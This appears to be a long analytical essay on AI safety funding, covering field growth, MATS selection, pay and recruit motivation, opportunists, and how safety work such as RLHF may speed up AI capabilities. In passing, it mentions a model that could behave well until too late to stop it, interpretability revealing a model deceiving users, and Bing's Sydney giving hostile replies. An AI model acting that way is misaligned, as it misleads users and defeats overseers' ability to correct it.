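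Even by the higher estimates, the field is small enough for many of its researchers to know one another. But a field of any size will have many inexperienced people if it grows quickly. If a field grows by 21% a year and nobody leaves, about a third of its people joined in the last two years, and at 40% a year about half did.

### What MATS's record can show

MATS is the obvious place to look for falling standards, because it began with five fellows and is now a major source of new researchers. Berger says it runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each and admits 4–7% of applicants. According to Kidd, MATS ran two such cohorts a year before moving to three in 2026.

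In an earlier comment, Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 15%. In the selection example, the top 15% of applicants average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.06 for the top 5%. So if applicants are as good as they were then, MATS has raised its standards while growing, which contradicts the assumption that a larger intake must be weaker. But the average applicant may have become weaker, because fame attracts people with little chance of getting in. They lower the acceptance rate without making the successful applicants any better.

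Berger also cites MATS's report that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Kidd gives the 80% figure for people who finished before 2025 and adds that 10% founded safety organisations or teams. These figures show impressive retention, but they don't measure how good the work is or how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. A programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants will pick many people who would have done well without it.

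The surveys address quality more directly but rely on alumni's self-reports. In the 2024 survey covered by *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 8% of alumni said the programme had made their publication "much higher" in quality, and 10% said it had sped up publication by more than six months. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, but according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, they volunteered to take part and were disproportionately engaged or successful.

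MATS reports that by early 2026 its fellows had co-authored more than 160 papers, which had been cited over 7,800 times. That is nearly 50 citations per paper, so other researchers are clearly noticing the work. But papers on popular topics also get cited more, so citations are a poor test of research quality in a field accused of crowding into those topics. Blind ratings of papers from early and late cohorts would be more useful, particularly if the raters also assessed work by applicants MATS narrowly rejected.

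### The dispute over ambition

A field can keep its technical standards and still drift towards easier problems. In 2026 Dan Braun, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that the median safety researcher should be much more ambitious, and that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". Braun praised people who had taken on ambitious problems without success and with little money or peer recognition.

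One respondent agreed about jobs, because AI companies push staff towards their current priorities, but not about funding. This respondent thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. The respondent also thought its apparent ambition had made matters worse by encouraging them to overstate their progress. The respondent was glad the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work, but couldn't think of an ambitious direction that deserved more encouragement.

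Braun replied with a list that included some interpretability, deep learning theory and agent foundations. Braun acknowledged that all of it had some funding, but said a person doing such work might earn ten times as much at an AI company. They disagreed partly because Braun sees a larger gap in expected value between ambitious and incremental work than the respondent does. Neither offered evidence that could settle the question.

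A Coefficient Giving grantmaker then said that over the previous year it had made about $40 million of grants for mathematical work on higher-assurance safety, by people who were trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the field's literature well. The grantmaker said this was not necessarily enough and that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more. Berger reports $157 million of technical safety grants in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The whole technical budget in 2024 was $46 million. The periods differ, but the $40 million for this one kind of ambitious work equals roughly a quarter of the 2025 total, which is evidence against the idea that growth has squeezed such work out.

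The number does not measure how hard the money was to get, and another reply to Braun still called the funding incentives badly broken. One person thought ambitious proposals faced a higher bar, and found this reasonable because good ambitious research is harder to do. Someone else guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate such proposals, and that most of those people had strong opinions and projects of their own. Grantmakers who lack that expertise may prefer projects with short-term milestones.

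Several people doubted that more ambition would help. One said that the median researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, and that a beginner learns more from a narrow question that can be answered quickly. Braun agreed that narrow projects are highly valuable, especially for new researchers, as long as people know why they are choosing them. If this is right, some of the modest work that accompanies rapid growth is training, and the field should judge it by what those researchers do later.

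It is less clear whether they will learn to choose better problems. Commenters said MATS had tried to teach "research taste", at least through 2024, with mixed results. One blamed the lack of feedback, since nobody could tell whether a fellow's taste had improved.

### Money given without judgement

An alignment researcher was much more pessimistic in an earlier LessWrong exchange about public funding, saying that the field would be better off with no funding than with government funding. Asked what would happen if the field received $100 billion a year, the researcher predicted that it would attract a great many projects that were about alignment in name only, and that these would soon make up more than 90% of the field.

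The argument depends on what the researcher called the "median researcher" problem, which is that the typical researcher decides which ideas spread, even if the best people in the field recognise bad work. Once most researchers are doing useless work, they train the newcomers, advise the funders, and have a strong incentive to defend standards that make their own work look good. Good researchers can still get money, but only by working around this system.

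The researcher's main analogy was cancer research. The researcher pointed to the low success rate of cancer drugs in clinical trials and thought it plausible that a tenfold cut in funding would leave the benefits roughly unchanged. Trials do eventually show which drugs work, but alignment has no comparable test, so the researcher expected bad work to do more damage in alignment than in cancer research.

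Others in the exchange found this overstated. One said secure, publicly funded jobs had helped French mathematicians win 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. Someone replied that mathematicians can check a proof, while an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. Another commenter cited machine learning, a huge field with a lot of public money that still makes progress. Experiments give its researchers fast feedback, as they do in some safety research. The original researcher accepted this but feared that a field drawn to problems with good feedback would neglect the most dangerous ones.

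The researcher was confident that $100 billion would do at most a tenth of the good it would do if benefits grew in proportion to funding. That sum is about 285 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, so a tenth of the proportional benefit would still be about 28 times the benefit of that commitment.

Ordinary duplication could account for a shortfall of that size. If money buys researchers at a constant price and output grows as R^λ, a 285-fold increase in researchers yields 28 times the output when λ is about 0.59. Jones and Williams put the plausible lower bound for λ at about 0.5, for economies where research standards had not collapsed. The researcher also distinguished between the money doing little good and doing net harm, and was confident of net harm only because the money would speed up AI progress. Leaving that effect aside, the researcher was much less certain.

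The exchange was also about money from politicians who would know almost nothing about the subject. The same researcher thought existing private funding had far better incentives, because its donors had understood the problem well enough to care about it before it was popular. Another participant disagreed, saying that grantmakers also rely mostly on superficial markers. The critics of Open Philanthropy asked for more grants from a funder with specialist staff, so the argument applies to their case only to the extent that those staff could not have told good projects from bad at a larger scale.

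## Higher pay and whom it attracts

Employers who want more researchers than they can find have to offer higher pay. Part of any large increase in AI safety funding will therefore go to people who would have done the work anyway, and the field will grow by less than its budget. Economists have good evidence of this effect in other sciences. It lowers the return on extra money without making it negative. Higher pay could do harm if it attracted people who were less able or cared less about the problem, and if they then hindered everyone else's work. Only one of three field experiments with public-service jobs found that promising more money led to worse recruits.

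### What a bigger payroll buys

Suppose safety organisations employ 100 researchers at $200,000 each and spend money on nothing else. Donors then raise the budget from $20 million to $30 million. The number of extra researchers depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage rise in willing researchers for each 1% rise in pay.

| Elasticity of supply | Researchers after the increase | Pay | Cost per extra researcher |
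|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $300,000 | Nobody extra to hire |
| 1 | 122 | $245,000 | $445,000 |
| 3 | 136 | $221,000 | $281,000 |
| Unlimited | 150 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Multiplying the budget by B multiplies the number of researchers by B^(ε/(1+ε)), where ε is the elasticity. At an elasticity of one, the field grows by 22%, with about $4.5 million of the new $10 million going to raises for the original 100 people and the other $5.5 million to the newcomers. At an elasticity of three, the field grows by 36%.

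Duplicated effort lowers the return further. If twice as many researchers produce 1.7 times as much research, the larger budget yields about 17% more at an elasticity of one and 26% more at an elasticity of three.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, used the same arithmetic to criticise American innovation policy. Spending on research is roughly the number of scientists times their average wage, so if the number cannot change, a subsidy only raises the wage. Romer suspected that supply responded slowly in part because students knew little about pay. A research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none sent their graduates' salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools did.

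Romer wanted the government to pay to train scientists instead of subsidising the employers who compete for them. AI safety donors can likewise expand MATS, which adds to the supply of researchers and holds pay down, or fund bigger payrolls at existing organisations, which pushes pay up.

### American research spending and scientists' wages

The best-known evidence comes from Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compared US government spending on research and development (R&D) with the wages of scientific staff in a large household survey. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and Goolsbee found that a significant fraction of any increase in spending went into higher wages.

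Federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gains, which makes it more likely that the spending caused the raises.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of R&D policy may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, the true effect is still between two-thirds and about three-quarters of the conventional figure. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money had gone to higher salaries, a stronger claim than Goolsbee makes in his own summary.

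Dutch data also support this. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, followed firms from 1997 to 2004 and found that when the share of R&D wages covered by a tax scheme rose by 10%, those wages rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run.

Goolsbee also argued that government money crowds out private invention, because firms without federal contracts have to pay the higher wages too. But *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) later found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D raised privately funded R&D by 5 to 6%. Private spending could rise simply because scientists cost more, but the paper also found that the additional private R&D made industries more productive, so at least some of it was real research.

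The supply of AI safety researchers is probably more elastic than the supply of American physicists was. A country that wants more physicists has to train them, whereas a field with only several hundred technical staff can recruit from the rest of machine learning. Experienced research leaders are harder to find because a summer programme cannot produce them, so extra money is more likely to raise pay at the top of the field than at the bottom. Goolsbee's concern about crowding out may also apply. If donors fund raises at nonprofits, government AI safety institutes, which already struggle to keep staff, will have to match them or lose more people.

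### Low pay as a test of motivation

Policymakers often argue for keeping pay low in jobs with a social purpose, so that only people who care about the work will want them. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, use a simple model to show when this is right. In the model, people who care more work harder, and people with more ability get more done. People apply if they prefer the job to their next-best option, which pays more for people with more ability.

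Suppose a safety nonprofit pays $150,000 a year. A programmer who could earn $200,000 elsewhere will take the job only if she values the work itself at $50,000 a year or more. For a star researcher who could earn $1 million, that figure is $850,000. If the nonprofit raises its pay to $250,000, the programmer will take the job even with no interest in safety, because it pays more than her alternative. The star researcher would still have to give up $750,000 a year to take it.

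After the raise, therefore, the programmer needs no special motivation to apply, while the star needs almost as much as before. Among applicants of any given ability, the average person cares less than before, but the ablest applicants still care a great deal. An employer that picks at random from this pool gets less committed staff, but one that can identify the ablest applicants can hire staff as committed as before.

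The model assumes that ability and concern for others are unrelated in the population, that employers can recognise ability at least roughly, and that commercial jobs reward ability more steeply than the job with a social purpose does. The last assumption fits AI very well.

### Three recruitment experiments

In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. It advertised the job at 106 sites. At 65 of them, chosen at random, it offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500), and at the rest it offered 3,750. All 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and commitment to public service.

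The higher wage attracted better applicants on every broad measure, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social programmes. Applicants at the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service, although the theory of low pay predicts that they would score lower.

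The higher wage also raised the acceptance rate for job offers from about 43% to 58%. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) used this increase in *Strengthening State Capabilities* to estimate an elasticity of labour supply of around 2, at which a 50% larger payroll buys 31% more staff. They did not measure how well the recruits did the job, and a score on a motivation test is weaker evidence than two years of work, especially when the people taking the test hope to be hired.

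The Zambian experiment did measure performance. In 2010 the government created the job of community health assistant in remote rural areas, and Ashraf and colleagues varied the recruitment posters across 48 districts. The posters in half the districts stressed serving the community, while those in the other half stressed a career in the health service, with promotion to roles such as nurse or clinical officer. Neither poster mentioned pay.

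Applicants who saw the career posters had better exam results. On average they also scored lower on concern for the community, 2.34 against 2.51, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The top-ranked candidates showed no such difference. The local hiring panels gave most weight to skills, so the career posters produced recruits who were more able and cared just as much about the community.

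All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so that later differences in their work would reflect who they were and not what the job offered them. To check this, Ashraf and colleagues gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards listing the benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others did, but this difference had disappeared after training.

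The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits than the others and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by a quarter. These recruits did not leave the job any sooner than the others. By 2019 only five of the original 307 health assistants had applied for the training that would lead to a higher post.

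In Uganda, more attractive advertising had the opposite effect. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women from its microfinance groups as part-time health promoters. The promoters visited households, gave health advice and sold goods such as soap and pain relievers, and their earnings varied widely. Erika Deserranno randomly assigned each group one of three leaflets, which stressed different parts of that range. One said that promoters earned up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), another up to 30,000, and the third at least 7,000.

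*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that advertising the highest earnings figure attracted 36% more applicants than advertising the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health care before were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that after two years, recruits from the high-pay groups were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Recruits from the low-pay groups also carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers.

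Some of the women may have quit because their earnings disappointed them. A leaflet advertising up to 200,000 shillings could lead women to expect more than most would earn. Ashraf and colleagues cite the same 14-point gap as the effect of earning less than expected. But disappointment cannot explain why former volunteers stayed away.

### Why the results differ

Candidates in Uganda knew little about a job that mixed charity with selling, so they used the pay to judge what kind of job it was. In a separate test with 6,845 women, about 40% of the comparison group thought the job put earning money before social goals. The share was 7 percentage points higher among women given the highest pay figure. Deserranno concludes that women with strong social motives read high pay as a sign that the job did less for the community.

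The employers also differed in how selective they could be. Zambian panels interviewed nearly five candidates for each post and could select for skill, while at BRAC a single officer chose from two or three applicants per vacancy. The jobs required different qualities too. The Zambian workers needed ability to diagnose common illnesses, whereas BRAC's part-time promoters set their own hours and had to be willing to make the visits.

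Like the Zambian case, AI safety requires skill and, judging by MATS's low admission rate, has many applicants. Most candidates can also find out what a safety organisation does without guessing from the salary. Those who do infer something from the salary may not infer what the Ugandan women did. Someone who recruited for an effective altruist organisation wrote in 2022 that candidates asked why such important work didn't pay above the market rate more often than they asked why it paid so much.

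However, all three experiments are a poor guide to AI safety in one respect, which is that its results are harder to measure. The Zambian government could count household visits and weigh children, but a safety organisation often cannot tell whether a research project has made AI any less dangerous. It has to rely on researchers to choose useful problems when easier ones would look just as good on a CV, and an uncommitted person can do more damage in that position than in a job with visible results. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that higher pay generally drives out motivated people, but they tell us less about how much harm a few unmotivated people would do in AI safety.

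### Underpaid compared with whom?

In March 2026 Berger wrote that some of the people Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit thought safety work at a big AI company was about as valuable as grantmaking, and could earn "millions of dollars a year" there. Coefficient Giving would not match that, but it was considering changes to make its own pay more competitive and expected to support other organisations in the field in doing the same.

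Safety nonprofits pay their most sought-after candidates far less than AI companies would. Turning down $2 million to earn $300,000 is strong evidence of motivation, and turning it down for $500,000 would be almost as strong. Low salaries may also screen out the wrong people. If the better-paid job is also safety work, someone who chooses it may care just as much about the cause and see no reason to do the work for less, whereas the usual theory would conclude that she doesn't care enough.

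A student whose alternative is an unpaid summer may find even a modest stipend generous, so a grant too small to attract an experienced engineer can still attract students with little interest in AI safety. A field can therefore pay too little at the top and too much at the bottom in the same year.

A donor can judge a raise by comparing its cost with what the extra or better person would achieve. Suppose a grantmaker handles $20 million a year and a stronger candidate would make those grants do 5% more good. Hiring the stronger candidate is then worth another $1 million a year. That would justify a very large raise for one hire, but giving everyone else the same raise would be much harder to justify.

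A general pay rise would have been expensive in the years in dispute. In 2025, an extra $100,000 for each of the field's roughly 1,100 full-time staff would have cost $110 million a year, although some worked for AI companies and would not have needed it. That is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, but two-thirds of what it committed in 2024. Paying ten people who were especially hard to replace an extra $500,000 each would have cost only $5 million.

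People also change jobs for reasons other than pay. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving staff on AI strategy left in 2025, and Berger didn't attribute their departures to pay. He noted that research nonprofits such as METR had become good places to do the same sort of work. Raises at one nonprofit may therefore attract people from another, which helps the field only if they do more good in the new job.

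### The warnings about opportunists

Some people feared that easy money would attract applicants who did not care about the cause. In 2022 effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding, had far more to spend than before, and the forum user CitizenTen (2022) wrote in *The Vultures Are Circling* that news of the money had spread. The post mentioned 16-year-olds who received more than the median American salary, a fellowship that offered teenagers $50,000 with no conditions, online groups devoted to gaming grant applications, and people who boasted that they had only had to feign interest in a cause.

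The post was less alarmist than its title. Its author wrote that sincere people still "far, far out number" the careerists, who were not yet an actual problem. The author opposed the obvious remedies, such as cutting risky grants, funding fewer young people or testing applicants' loyalty to the movement. When readers asked for evidence, the author said it was hearsay and anecdotes.

Another forum post that spring focused more on how money affects sincere people. A student who receives free flights, retreats and a salary for running a university group has little reason to examine the group's ideas critically. The post's author had met several organisers who were not convinced that the long-term future should take priority but worked on it because that was where the money was. The author still thought the spending was probably very good overall.

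Readers of that post disagreed about whether frugality had ever been a good filter. One said that a willingness to live cheaply had once been a hard-to-fake sign of altruism, but that low pay also drives away people with children, people from poor families, and people who want an ordinary middle-class life and could have done a lot of good. A community organiser said that the new recruits were a more mixed group than the earlier ones, who had often accepted a financial loss, but thought the change was good on balance.

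A third 2022 post argued that opportunists would do more harm than wasting their grants. It claimed that dishonest people prefer colleagues who won't expose them, so they distort what decision-makers hear and push honest people out. Left unchecked, the post argued, a movement that was half opportunists would eventually consist almost entirely of them. It based this argument on how large companies decay.

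Several readers thought this was exaggerated. They said that funders rejected many sincere applicants and that anyone who wanted a second grant would have to show results. That defence is weaker in AI safety, where results are hard to judge. One reader added that a very high bar can reward dishonesty, since a company that hires only the top scorers in interviews may mostly get people who looked up the questions beforehand.

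The third post offered little evidence that opportunists had received funding. Its author had spoken to one recipient of a substantial grant who admitted that the case for it was tenuous by the donor's own standards, but the author expected the project to do a lot of good if it succeeded. The author could recall only one person being expelled from the movement. This fits either a few bad grants among many or a bigger problem that nobody had looked for. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed that November, which removed much of the money before anyone could find out.

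The expected wealth from AI companies has renewed the warnings. A 2026 forum post, *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?*, quotes CitizenTen at length and questions whether it is wise to announce that tens of billions of dollars are coming. Its author would not mind recruits who treat the work as "just another job" and worries mainly about scammers. Another 2026 post proposes holding grants to AI labs in escrow until hardware sensors confirm that the labs are doing the safety work they promised. Neither post names an opportunist who has received money.

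A reader who replied to *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* expected a lower funding bar to draw many more people into AI safety and thought some good projects would come from founders with no history in effective altruism. This reader wanted funders to build up their grantmaking before the money arrives, so that they could still examine applications properly.

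## Safety money that speeds up AI capabilities

Money given for AI safety can also help companies build more powerful AI. Donors have paid for research that made models more useful and trained people who later joined the teams that build them. They have also backed a company that promised to be careful and a nonprofit whose staff left to found a start-up. Most of these spillovers are tiny compared with what the AI industry spends on itself, so the case that they outweigh the good done by safety work depends on a few methods and companies whose influence was far greater than their funding would suggest.

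### Eighteen days or twenty-six minutes

Faster progress does harm mainly by leaving less time to prepare. Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and a safety programme directly lowers it by 0.05 points. If the programme also brings powerful AI forward by a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days, the two effects cancel out.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk by 5 percentage points should accept losing less than four days, while someone who thinks it would cut the risk by 0.2 points should accept losing three months. People who expect AI to be safe and very beneficial see delay as harmful, so they would count a spillover into capabilities as a benefit.

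A second estimate is based on spending. Suppose the programme costs $100 million and 10% of that, or $10 million, acts like ordinary spending on AI capabilities. AI companies raised about $202 billion in venture funding in 2025, according to Crunchbase figures in The Next Web (2026), so the $10 million would be about 0.005% of the total. If progress is proportional to spending, that would bring powerful AI forward by about 26 minutes. The real figure should be lower, because venture funding leaves out what companies like Google and Microsoft spend from their own revenue. One forum commenter's figure of more than $600 billion a year for all AI investment would give about nine minutes.

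Eighteen days is about a thousand times as long as 26 minutes, so to cancel the programme's benefit, its $10 million of spillover would have to speed up AI as much as $10 billion of ordinary spending.

The second estimate assumes that a spillover matters in proportion to its cost. That is reasonable for the salary of one more competent engineer, but not for a method that every company adopts or a company that sets off a race, because a few million dollars at the right time can help produce either. If a programme has a one-in-20 chance of producing something that makes powerful AI arrive a year earlier, the expected loss is 18 days, which cancels the benefit. Even at one in 1,000, the expected loss is about nine hours, or about 20 times the 26 minutes.

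### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known candidate for such a method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. A model trained only to predict text may contain the information needed to answer a question but still ramble or change the subject. RLHF adds little information but makes the model much better at doing what the user wants, which is both a goal of alignment research and what customers pay for.

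In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge a model's actions and train it on those judgements. He expected basic versions to run into trouble, because people struggle to judge the consequences of complicated actions and a model could behave well until it was too late to stop it. But several proposed remedies use the same method, including one in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

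Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in the harder problems that would come afterwards. He wanted to get the basic version working and then study how it failed. An early attempt with language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up, but a larger team finished its first such project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and a follow-up paper brought the method close to ready for use in products. Some of the team then moved on to that work, which grew into a separate team.

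His main answer to the charge of speeding up AI was that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves as it became more valuable. He also expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of total progress, since they were few and were not trying to speed it up. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. If each year of acceleration adds 1 percentage point of risk, four days would add about 0.01 points.

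Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would have gained less time than it seemed. People would have underestimated what models could do, and progress would have come more abruptly once they found out. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to the dangerous kind, so he thought slowing progress early was not worth speeding it up later.

ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and the critics thought it proved him wrong. One of them, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The critic also doubted that others would soon have developed the method, because the only other capabilities-focused lab that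 had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat interface, and to the public's ignorance of how much language models had already improved. He pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained on answers that human reviewers had rated highly and a later one trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference. Other commenters noted that the later model might also have had better training data, which would make RLHF's contribution even smaller. But one commenter who had tried the earlier model in conversation found ChatGPT much better.

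The critic soon cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as further evidence. Sydney had become notorious for hostile replies, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, the next best method had produced something no company could sell. That would greatly weaken Christiano's claim that imitation was nearly as good as RLHF, but the argument rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney.

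The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first appeared. The critic counted $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, so the extra $10 billion was only 2–5% of the total. Christiano was willing to accept that, and thought such an increase might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. He put the overall effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic thought the new money would speed up AI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it would fund work aimed directly at human-level systems. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

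Under the earlier assumption, one to four weeks would add 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points of risk, and ten weeks would add about 0.19. RLHF accounts for only part of any of these increases. Still, even one week is nearly 400 times as long as 26 minutes, so the cost of the original research is a poor guide to its effect.

Another commenter told Christiano that the safety researchers had achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm if not. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that one has to weigh the harm against the good. His reply answers the dilemma but also limits his defence, because the more certain it is that companies would soon have built RLHF, the less safety researchers gained by building it first.

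Reinforcement learning now looks more important commercially than it did in early 2023. Companies now also use it to train models to carry out long software tasks, with automatic grades in place of human ratings. RLHF gave them experience with this kind of training, but automatic tests of whether code works don't depend on human feedback. AI venture funding also kept growing, by more than 75% in 2025 alone. That growth could reflect the race the critic feared, or it could have happened because models kept improving for other reasons. Nobody can rerun those years without RLHF, and the few weeks in dispute are too short to detect in the historical record.

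### When safety work decides whether a company releases a model

Useful safety research can also backfire in a way that counting days doesn't capture, by leading a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will release a powerful system only if it estimates the risk of disaster at below 2%. Safety work lowers the risk from 3% to 1%, so the company releases it. The work has added one percentage point of risk if the company would otherwise have held the system back, but it has removed two if a less careful competitor would otherwise have released something similar at 3%.

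The effect is worst when the remaining danger doesn't show up in current models. A method that fixes every problem in today's models, but not one that appears only in much stronger systems, helps a company sell products and makes it falsely confident about its next model. If failures instead get worse gradually, there is less to worry about, because each improvement reduces the damage.

### Interpretability and capability evaluations

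According to *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, people now raise the same worry about interpretability and evaluations. Interpretability research might reveal that a model is deceiving its users, but understanding why a model makes a mistake may also help an engineer correct it or design a better model.

If companies would pay for such a project anyway, a grant adds little to either safety or capabilities. The most worrying grants would fund work that companies would value but had not thought of. Grantmakers can rarely identify these grants in advance.

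Evaluations are linked more directly to capabilities because a good test can also be used to train a model. An evaluator builds a realistic task and a program that grades the result. A developer can then have a model attempt the task thousands of times and reward the attempts that score well. The Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网, 2026) describes a test, released that May, that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. Its maker, Mechanize, also builds tasks that AI companies use to train their models.

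Defenders of evaluations can answer that governments and the public need to know what models can do before they can respond to the danger. Evaluators can keep their tasks private, which makes it harder to train on them. Companies also now buy training tasks from specialist suppliers, so a donor-funded test adds less to capabilities than it did when nobody else was building such tasks. Public benchmarks that mostly track general capability are harder to defend, because they may do little for safety.

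### People who move to capabilities work

Training programmes can produce capabilities researchers as well as safety researchers. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has acknowledged that some of its grantees go on to work at companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind. The manager thought taking a safety job there was a good to great idea, though reasonable people could disagree, but was fairly strongly against taking other jobs at the big labs. People usually justify those other jobs as a way to build skills, but the manager thought an ordinary machine learning job elsewhere would teach nearly as much, and feared that working at a lab could distort people's beliefs.

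MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. The rest include people in academia or unrelated jobs. If 5 of every 100 graduates joined capabilities teams that already employ 10,000 researchers of similar ability, they would add 0.05% to the workforce and save it about four hours a year. The gain would be close to zero if the companies would otherwise have hired five other people.

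As with money, the average could be misleading. A former grantee who leads a major advance matters more than hundreds in ordinary jobs, and a selective programme looks for people who could lead one. The 80% figure also includes people in safety jobs at AI companies, whose work may make those companies' products more useful, as RLHF did.

### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety concerns probably sped up AI most by helping to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Very little of this help came from research grants. According to the LTFF manager, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind partly out of concern for safety, and Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to their first investor, Peter Thiel. An introduction costs nothing, so any calculation based on spending would leave it out.

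OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and presented their company as a more safety-focused developer. One of them, Dario Amodei, had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI and persuaded him to start with real human feedback instead of first testing the method with simulated ratings. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 as an investor rather than a donor.

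Another person in the discussion with the LTFF manager thought the worst harm came from people in the community who worked directly on capabilities and found some justification for it, and that practically none came from research meant for safety. The manager mostly agreed, but thought RLHF was probably the strongest technical exception and was also a bit worried about constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles.

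Founding a frontier company can also be good for safety. Its researchers can study the strongest models, and its leaders can support regulation that competitors would oppose. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm of adding a competitor to the race depends on how the company behaves and on who would have taken its place. We can't infer much from this about the effect of a grant to an independent research group.

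### Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, a frontier developer, and as part of the arrangement Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board for a few years. He has said that the aim was to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage, and that, all else equal, it is bad for AI to advance faster.

The grant attracted criticism at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that the money mattered less to OpenAI, which also worked on capabilities, than the public endorsement of a respected safety funder.

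In the main defence of the grant, a commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* agreed with Hoffman about the money and rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without it. The commenter said Sam Altman did not need the money to avoid a bad deal elsewhere and was inviting Open Philanthropy to join in. Karnofsky's role on the board, in the commenter's view, was to make room for safety and governance concerns and encourage the other leaders to spend time on them.

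OpenAI already existed in 2017, so the grant cannot have created it, but it may have helped OpenAI grow or recruit people who cared about safety. Suppose OpenAI has brought powerful AI forward by two years. The grant would need to be responsible for only 2.5% of that speedup to have brought powerful AI forward by 18 days. A share that small is impossible to measure, and so is the benefit of the board seat. The commenter conceded that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes.

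The grant therefore did an unknown amount of harm, but it is a useful example of how a grant's cost can be a misleading guide to its effect. Even if the whole industry had been spending only $10 billion a year in 2017, $30 million of ordinary capabilities spending would have sped it up by about a day, so any serious damage from the grant came through the endorsement.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

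Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that studies what drives AI progress and forecasts its effects, received safety money. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* lists a $188,558 grant that Open Philanthropy made as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, after earlier support in June 2022.

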